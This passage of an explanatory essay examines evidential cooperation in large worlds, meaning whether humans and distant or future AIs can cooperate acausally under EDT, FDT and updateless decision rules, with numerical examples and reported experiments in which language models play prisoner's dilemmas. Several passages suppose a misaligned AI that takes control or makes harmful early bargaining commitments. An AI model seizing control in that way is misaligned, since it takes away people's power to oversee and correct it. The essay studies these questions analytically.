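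They then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. In their more complex version of the dilemma, cooperating meant approximating one mathematical function and defecting meant approximating another. Each player received −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. The two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.3.

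In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. The networks learned to cooperate with their copies and defect against the random networks. When they then trained against each other, they quickly unlearned some of their cooperation, but 26 of the 28 runs still ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.8. The researchers caution that learning to tell copies from random networks may not prepare a network for a well-trained opponent that doesn't cooperate.

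A human and a distant AI have no such signal, because nobody can observe both of them and report how much their policies differ. An accurate private estimate could not replace it, because the score supports cooperation by changing when one player's policy changes, in a way the other player can observe. If a person becomes less generous, a distant AI cannot observe the change. She has only her own choice as evidence.

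A trusted third party could provide similarity scores for AIs on Earth, but the AIs would have to judge whether a score was relevant. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 percent for their similarity to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, with full cooperation starting at scores of 60 to 80 percent. In further tests with five of the nine, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognized that such a score was worthless, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time when it was 100 percent. People may make similar mistakes, since research cited by Kundu and colleagues found that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

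Overestimating similarity can still help if both sides do it. When models played each other using their measured agreement on the hard exam questions, they almost always defected and achieved about 2 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. When they used their own inflated ratings of similarity instead, they achieved about 62 percent.

### Estimates that nothing can check

If a shared mistake can lead to a good outcome, it is less clear what would make an estimate of correlation correct. Suppose Ada and Ben are jointly deciding whether to spend some resources on a distant AI's goals, in the hope that it is spending some on theirs. Ada thinks the AI will help with a probability of 90 percent if they do and 30 percent if they don't, a correlation of 0.6. Ben's figures are 60 and 55 percent, a correlation of 0.05. Whichever option they choose, they can never test their estimates for the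 other one. And because the AI is out of reach, they won't learn whether it helped under the option they did choose.

Evidential correlations are therefore arguably subjective in a stronger sense than ordinary probabilities. Two agents with different evidence about tomorrow's weather will disagree, but they can check their forecasts against what happens. Ada and Ben could agree about every checkable fact, including every theorem, and still disagree about the correlation. What the AI's procedure outputs is a fact, but there is no further fact about what it would have output if their own procedure had reached a different answer.

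Agents can still use experience to improve their estimates of how their choices correlate. Before choosing, an agent doesn't know which option it will take, so it uses the same habits of judgment to predict the result of each. When it can observe the result of the option it takes, it learns how well those habits predict, and over many decisions it can discard the ones that predict badly. Very capable agents might therefore come to similar views about correlations even without testing them directly.

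How far powerful agents would converge on the same methods for predicting minds depends on what good prediction requires. If a small set of methods is enough to predict nearly everything about how minds behave, every powerful agent will probably find it. If each additional method helps only a little, agents with different histories may settle on different sets that do equally well on everything they can test. Convergence seems least likely on the predictions that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) depends on, because agents get no feedback on them.

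Agents can also keep a wrong estimate of their similarity even when they can observe each other. An agent that underestimates its correlation with a partner will defect, see the partner defect, and never learn what would have happened if it had cooperated. It could experiment by sometimes cooperating at random, but it would learn little from the outcome about what a similar reasoner does when the agent cooperates for a reason.

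Such disagreements matter because each side acts on its own estimate. Suppose a person and an AI can each give up 1 to provide the other with 5. Giving is then worthwhile if the correlation exceeds 0.2. If the person estimates 0.3 and the AI estimates 0.1, only the person gives, and no observation could show that either made a mistake. If she learned the AI's estimate, she would have to lower her own, because an AI with an estimate that low won't give, whatever she decides. Treutlein's model avoids this problem by assuming that all players share the same prior beliefs, and he calls relaxing this assumption an important task for future work.

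### Comparing methods of judgment

One proposal is to compare the habits of judgment behind Ada's and Ben's estimates by testing those habits on questions that do have answers. This is more promising than averaging the estimates, which would ignore how each of them reached theirs.

The idea comes from logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each contains many simple programs, called traders, that bet on the statements. Traders that predict well gain money and so have more influence on the probabilities. One can think of Ada's and Ben's judgment as two collections of traders, and combine them by taking the most successful traders from each. Another method, which takes more computation, is to put all the traders in one market from the start and give them all the information that either person has. This corrects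 for traders that did well only because their rivals predicted badly.

Ada and Ben might each predict how various people and AI models will respond to arguments that neither of them has read. For each argument, they would make one prediction in case they find it convincing and another in case they don't. After reading the argument and seeing the responses, they could score whichever prediction applied. If Ben's predictions were better over several hundred arguments, they should move toward his estimate for the distant AI.

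This is a sensible way to settle disagreements between people, but it assumes that their judgment about nearby minds carries over to distant ones, which they can't test. They could also learn too much, because the experience that makes a method good at estimating a correlation may include facts that settle one of the choices in question. There may be no point at which they know enough to judge the correlation but not enough to foresee the choice. The proposal also doesn't help a human and a distant AI agree with each other, because they can't pool their methods or compare their records.

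### Acting as if correlations are high

A person who can't settle on an estimate might still argue about which possibility to plan for. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein 2018) outlines three such arguments that ECL should affect what people do. Finnveden pointed to one of them, the wager on correlations, as an argument for acting as if one's choice is evidence about more than exact copies.

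For example, suppose she is 90 percent confident that her choice is evidence only about the choices of 1,000 exact copies. She gives a 10 percent chance that it is also evidence about the choices of a billion other agents, each with a correlation of 0.01. Together, those agents would count as much as ten million more copies. Weighted by the 10 percent chance, that is one million, a thousand times the number of exact copies, so the less likely possibility dominates her decision.

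*The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) applies the same reasoning to decision theory. It argues that an altruist who is considerably more confident in CDT should still follow EDT when the two conflict, because the existence of agents whose choices correlate with hers raises the stakes if EDT is right. This assumes that she should hedge between theories according to what is at stake under each. The stakes could also partly cancel if many distant agents reason as she does but have exactly opposite goals, because pursuing her own goals would then be evidence of harm as well as good.

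The earlier objection to the wager on correlations was that the additional agents might also share her values. Suppose that with each gift, the giver loses 1 and agents on the other side gain 5. If all of the billion additional agents share her values, giving is evidence that ten million of them will each lose 1 and get nothing in return, so the wager favors keeping her resources. If half of them have other values, she can expect to gain 25 million and lose only about 5 million.

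She could instead wager that her correlation with agents who have different values is high relative to her correlation with those who share hers, but this works only if the link across values is strong where it exists. Suppose she sees a 90 percent chance that her correlation is 1 in 1,000 with like-minded agents and zero with everyone else, and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 100 with all of them. Her average correlation is then 19 in 10,000 with like-minded agents and 10 in 10,000 with the rest, a ratio of 53 percent. The ratio was about 1 percent in the earlier example of the 10 percent shortcut, where the strengths were reversed. The earlier example seems more realistic, because a shared background is likely to create a strong link but only between similar agents, while a general argument reaches more agents but probably links them more weakly.

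### When estimates are too vague

The evidence may not justify any particular number. Suppose that, after weighing all of it, a person can say only that her cross-values correlation is between 0.1 percent and 100 percent of her same-values correlation. If the two groups are equally large, she should make any gift worth more than 1,000 times what she gives up and refuse any gift worth less than what she gives up. Whether she should make a gift between those limits depends on where in the range the ratio of the two correlations lies.

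She could pick a number in the middle of the range, but the result depends on which average she uses. The ordinary average is about 50 percent, which would justify any gift worth more than twice its cost. The geometric mean is about 3 percent, which would require a gift to be worth about 32 times its cost. Finnveden's model has the same problem. With his other guesses unchanged, this range would give a random civilization's values anywhere from 18 percent of the weight of our own, the same as without ECL, to 100 percent.

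A small gift would be justified anywhere in this range. If returns grow with the square root of resources, the best share of her resources to give away runs from about one millionth at the bottom of the range to one half at the top. Giving a millionth would barely reduce what she could achieve for herself, and would provide the other side with about 0.1 percent of what it could achieve with all of her resources. But the gift is justified only if she can rule out a correlation of zero or less and knows how to benefit the other side.

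Vague estimates are also a problem for the wagers. Suppose she is 90 percent confident in CDT, under which a gift has a value of minus 1. Under EDT, she can say only that its value is between minus 10 million and plus 25 million. If she weighs the theories by their stakes, the gift is worth between about minus 1 million and plus 2.5 million, so the large stakes that give her reason to follow EDT also leave her unable to tell whether giving is good or bad. She could avoid this by acting as if her choices had no acausal effects, but that is also a wager, and its only advantage is that it makes the decision easier.

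## When the AI knows more or chooses later

A person deciding whether to help distant AIs doesn't know what any of them has chosen. A powerful AI, by contrast, might have records of the civilization that built it and simulations of many others, so it could know what civilizations like ours tend to do, or even what one of them did. Under EDT, this knowledge can remove the AI's reason to return a favor, no matter how similar its reasoning is to ours.

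Choosing later makes no difference by itself. In Hofstadter's game, the other player's answer could already be in a sealed envelope. An AI that decides a billion years after us is in the same position, as long as it has not learned what we chose.

### How knowledge removes the reason to reciprocate

Suppose a person and an AI can each give up 1 so that the other gets 5. The copying probability is 0.4, and otherwise the person gives half the time. Before the AI knows her choice, it should think there is a 70 percent chance that she gives if it gives, and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. Giving is therefore worth 5 × 0.7 − 1, or 2.5, and keeping is worth 5 × 0.3, or 1.5. An AI that follows EDT will give.

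Now suppose the AI learns her choice before making its own. If she gave, it has her 5 whatever it does, so it ends up with 4 if it gives and 5 if it keeps. If she kept, it ends up with −1 if it gives and 0 if it keeps. Either way, it does better by keeping. A person who foresees this will expect the AI to keep regardless of her choice, so she keeps too, and both get 0 when they could have had 4 each.

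An EDT agent that foresaw this would prefer not to find out. By the figures above, staying ignorant and giving is worth 2.5 to the AI, compared with 1.5 for finding out and then keeping.

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with a variant of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people each choose between adding $2 to every other player's winnings and adding $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. One player takes a postcard marked "C" to the post office, where a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting these games says that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice is now almost no evidence about the others' choices, so defecting is better. But the postal worker has given the other players similar predictions, and they have defected for the same reason. Defecting would also have been better if the postal worker had predicted that everyone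 else would cooperate. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", since all the players would have been better off without the predictions, even though each had reason to act on the one they received.

An imperfect prediction can also have this effect. Cooperating costs a player $5, and each additional cooperator earns that player $2. An EDT player therefore has reason to cooperate only if their own cooperation is evidence of more than 2.5 additional cooperators among the other 19, which requires an average correlation above about 0.13. Any forecast that lowers the correlation below that level gives the player reason to defect.

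### One choice or the whole distribution

If a developer and an AI deal only with each other, the AI loses all its evidential influence when it learns the developer's choice. It loses less of this influence if it learns only how often people in general give. In the earlier example of the generous sisters, each knew that the other cooperated 90 percent of the time, but their choices were still linked because neither knew how the other had judged a particular argument.

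When there are vast numbers of civilizations, an AI that knows only what its own makers chose has learned about one civilization out of perhaps a billion, which hardly changes what its choice indicates about the rest. But if it knew that exactly 300 million of the billion had given, its own choice could still be evidence about which civilizations gave, but not about how many did. It would then have no evidential reason to give if every gift were worth the same to it.

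An AI is more likely to have a large sample than an exact total. Oesterheld points out that someone who is confident that 0.1 percent of evolved agents cooperate should raise that estimate only slightly on learning that one of them does. At best, the AI's own choice is one more observation of this kind. If its estimate is based on a million simulated civilizations, its correlation with any other civilization is about one in a million. Across a billion civilizations, its choice to give would still be evidence of about 1,000 more givers, which could easily outweigh its own sacrifice.

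What an AI gains through its correlation with civilizations like ours might not outweigh the sacrifices of other AIs with the same values. An AI could know a great deal about civilizations like ours, because it came from one, and much less about other AIs in its position. Suppose its correlation is initially 1 in 100 with civilizations like ours and 3 in 100 with like-minded AIs, and the two groups are equally large. It should then make any gift that provides more than three times what it gives up. If studying civilizations like ours reduces the first correlation to 1 in 1,000 and leaves the second unchanged, a gift has to provide more than 30 times what the AI gives up. The AI then has less reason to help humans, even if it has learned nothing bad about them.

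Some knowledge doesn't reduce an agent's influence on average. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, distinguishes evidence about how similar two agents are from evidence about what they choose. Let *d* be the AI's evidential correlation with the person, and let *d_e* be the same correlation after the AI learns some fact *e*. If each possible finding is equally likely whichever option the AI takes, then

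d = Σ P(e) × d_e,

where the sum covers all possible findings. Learning *e* can raise or lower the correlation, but the expected correlation stays the same. The person's choice does not meet this condition, because a finding that she gave is more likely if the AI gives.

In one of Finnveden's examples, two agents can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a cheap test will show them both whether their correlation is 0.5 or 0.1. If the two results are equally likely, paying without the test loses 10 cents on average, because the average correlation of 0.3 gives an expected return of only 90 cents. Paying only if the result is 0.5 gains 25 cents on average, before the cost of the test. Both agents should therefore take the test.

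An EDT agent should therefore want to learn how humans reason but not what they choose. The two are hard to separate in practice because a simulation detailed enough to show how people reason about ECL would probably also show what they decide.

### Choosing as if uninformed

Updateless choice is a way to keep the influence without avoiding the knowledge. Oesterheld explains it with the counterfactual mugging problem. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. After tails, it asks the player for $100. After heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. A player who has seen tails can only lose by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100.

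A player who thought of this in advance would commit to paying. She can't anticipate every such case, so Oesterheld argues that she should adopt a general rule of doing whatever she would have committed to before learning the facts. Someone who follows this rule still responds to information. For example, she throws away an apple that tastes foul, because she would have planned to do that. The rule changes her choice only in unusual cases where acting on the information would have looked like a bad policy beforehand.

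FDT can give the same result if it evaluates whole policies, which are rules that assign an action to each thing the AI might learn. But it counts the 0.4 link only to the extent that the person and the AI share a decision procedure. The table applies each theory to the example and shows the value to the AI of giving minus the value of keeping.

| Theory the AI follows | Before it learns her choice | After it learns that she gave | After it learns that she kept |
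|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **EDT** | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **EDT with updateless choice** | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **FDT with whole policies, shared procedure** | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **FDT with whole policies, no shared procedure** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The third and fourth rows compare always giving with never giving, judged by what the AI knew at the start. A policy of giving only if the person gave could be better than either. If it is as closely linked to her choice as always giving is, it is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the AI never gives to someone who kept everything. The conditional policy would beat never giving at any correlation above one ninth, while always giving needs a correlation above one fifth. However, the person can't make her gift depend on the AI's, so it is less clear that this policy corresponds to anything she might do.

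A CDT agent could solve the problem by committing before it is copied, but committing early would not work with a distant person, because the commitment would have no causal effect on that person's choice.

### What updateless choice demands

An updateless AI has to make a sacrifice even after it knows that it will get nothing in return. It also needs to have adopted this way of choosing early enough. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent would make itself only partly updateless.

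In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play for them in a game where a player can cooperate by paying $1 to send the other $10. One program always defects. The other is updateless and calculates on the assumption that Bob's program, if it is also updateless, will make the same choice. Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob has chosen the updateless program. Hers would calculate that cooperating is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, so it would cooperate. But Alice believes that her choice of program is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what any program will do. By her estimate, the updateless program would waste $1, so she picks the one that defects.

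Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent would want its successor to help the agents that were correlated with the original agent when it made the change, and not those correlated only with the successor. So an EDT agent has an evidential reason to commit to repaying humans only if it does so before learning what they chose.

An AI trained on human records has information about human behavior before it makes its first decision, so it may never have had a chance to commit without that information. To be updateless about it, the AI would have to ask what it would have wanted in a state of ignorance it was never in. It would also need to decide what probabilities it would have assigned in that state, and different answers could lead to different policies. Oesterheld mentions arguments for updateless choice that don't require an earlier chance to commit, but he considers them less obvious and not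 well established.

Knowing who has power can also harm cooperation, even when neither side knows what the other chose. Finnveden describes two agents who each have a 50 percent chance of gaining power and could agree that the winner will help the loser. If the winner gives up 1 to give the loser 5, and both can count on the agreement, each expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1, or 2, beforehand. Once one has won, it loses 1 and gains nothing by keeping the agreement. A misaligned AI in power already knows that it won, so to keep such an agreement it would have to be updateless about this too.

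FDT has a related difficulty. The AI sees the person's choice before making its own, but she has to choose without knowing the AI's, so a shared procedure would receive different inputs. If the procedure treats these as separate problems, changing its answer to the AI's problem need not change its answer to hers. FDT restores the reason to give only if one general policy produces both answers.

Humans may sometimes be the informed side, for example when they owe a payment to an early AI that has already kept its part of a deal. An updateless person might pay even though she learns nothing new about the AI by paying, because a policy of paying looked best before she knew what it had done. This is probably the closest human counterpart to a powerful AI's decision to reward a civilization that has already helped it. If informed AIs reason about such debts as we do, whether we pay our debts is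 some evidence about whether they will pay theirs.

### When the two follow different theories

The person's choice can be evidence about the AI's choice even if they follow different decision theories, but the evidence is weaker and depends on why she chose as she did. Suppose she follows EDT and expects the AI to learn her choice. An AI that follows CDT or ordinary EDT will keep everything whatever she does, so her correlation with it is zero. Suppose her correlation with an updateless AI is 0.4. If she thinks the AI is equally likely to be updateless or not, her overall correlation is 0.2, and giving up 1 for a chance at 5 only breaks even. She should give only if she thinks the AI is more likely than not to be updateless.

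Even the 0.4 may be too high. She would give because her choice is evidence about something she doesn't know, while an updateless AI would give because the policy looked good before it knew. Both have to judge whether agents like them are similar enough to make mutual help worthwhile, and her decision is evidence about the AI's if it depends on that judgment. If it depends mainly on whether she accepts EDT, it is evidence about which theory the AI follows, which is useful only if she doesn't already know. Her decision is also weak evidence about whether the AI will give after learning her choice, because she has never had to make that kind of decision.

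Oesterheld notes that superrationality works under most non-causal decision theories, so agents who follow different ones could all cooperate, but they might disagree about when to. For example, suppose the person and the AI have a correlation of 0.4 but only a 10 percent chance of running the same procedure. Her theory counts the correlation, so she expects 2 in return for giving up 1. If the AI follows FDT, it counts only the chance of a shared procedure, so it expects 0.5 in return and keeps its 1. If she can work this out, she should no longer believe that her correlation with the AI is 0.4.

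### Influence in one direction

Differences in knowledge can also make influence one-way. Finnveden gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice has a correlation of 0.5 with Bob's, Bob's has the same correlation with Carol's, and Carol's with Alice's. There is no influence in the opposite direction, perhaps because each has already seen evidence of what one of the others did.

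Sending money to Bob gives Alice evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which does nothing for Alice. Sending it to Carol gives Alice evidence that Bob will send money to her, so this choice is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents, to Alice. Each should therefore help the agent who can influence them, even though they can't influence that agent in return.

An AI that knows what humans chose might have a superrational reason to help them. Its choice would have to be evidence about the choice of another agent that could help it, and that agent would need a similar reason. Finnveden thinks this normally requires a closed circle of influence or an infinite line.

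A circle seems unlikely if each agent knows the choices of every less-informed agent. The best-informed AI would know what all the others had chosen, so it would have no evidential reason to help anyone. The next-best-informed agent could foresee this and would have no reason to help either, and so on down to the humans. An infinite line would avoid the problem because there would always be a better-informed agent to influence. Uncertainty could also help, since an AI that doesn't know whether it is the best informed might still expect its choice to be evidence about the choice of an agent that knows more.

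### Leaving the decision to successors

Humans could leave many of these questions to better-informed successors, such as future people or aligned AIs. Finnveden is inclined to do this for most questions about what humanity should eventually do. His main concern is whether anything has to happen sooner. If DiGiovanni is right that ECL may not be able to guide humans and early AIs, they also lose less by waiting.

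But some opportunities will pass. A developer can shape an AI's values during training, and may have no further chance if the AI turns out misaligned and takes control. There might then be no human successors to reconsider the question. Finnveden notes that AI is advancing quickly and thinks humans may soon have a rare chance to affect, for better or worse, how well misaligned AIs' values are served. This is a good reason to study the question now, but a weaker reason to act, because he finds it hard to tell which changes would help.

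Waiting also gives successors time to learn too much. If they follow EDT and learn how distant civilizations behave before deciding how to act on ECL, they may understand other agents' values very well but have little influence left. Finnveden points out that no existing formal decision theory is immune to harm from information, so a general plan to learn more first is not entirely safe.

Committing early also has risks. An AI might bind itself before others do to get a better bargaining position, but if two AIs each commit to accepting no less than 70 percent of some resource, no division can satisfy both. Finnveden describes premature commitments as a gamble that might benefit one side but could leave everyone worse off. This danger mainly affects agents that can predict or observe each other's commitments, so it is less serious between a human and a distant AI. It could matter for AIs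 on Earth, or for an AI that later meets other civilizations.

Finnveden lists preventing AIs from making bad early decisions as one way to improve how they treat distant civilizations, since people can more easily affect decisions that AIs make soon after an intervention. ECL might discourage commitments that harm everyone, because making one would be evidence that others make them too. But careless thinking about ECL could make such mistakes more likely.

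A narrow early commitment seems safer than either settling everything now or leaving everything open. Humans could commit to helping agents whose choices were linked to theirs before they learned what those agents did, and leave it to their successors to work out who those agents are and what they want. Finnveden thinks an EDT agent would similarly choose a successor that keeps looking for evidence about its parent's correlations and changes whom it helps accordingly. The successor must not treat its parent's choice as part of this evidence, because once that choice is fixed, nobody else appears to have any influence over it. Finnveden is not sure exactly what procedure the successor would follow.
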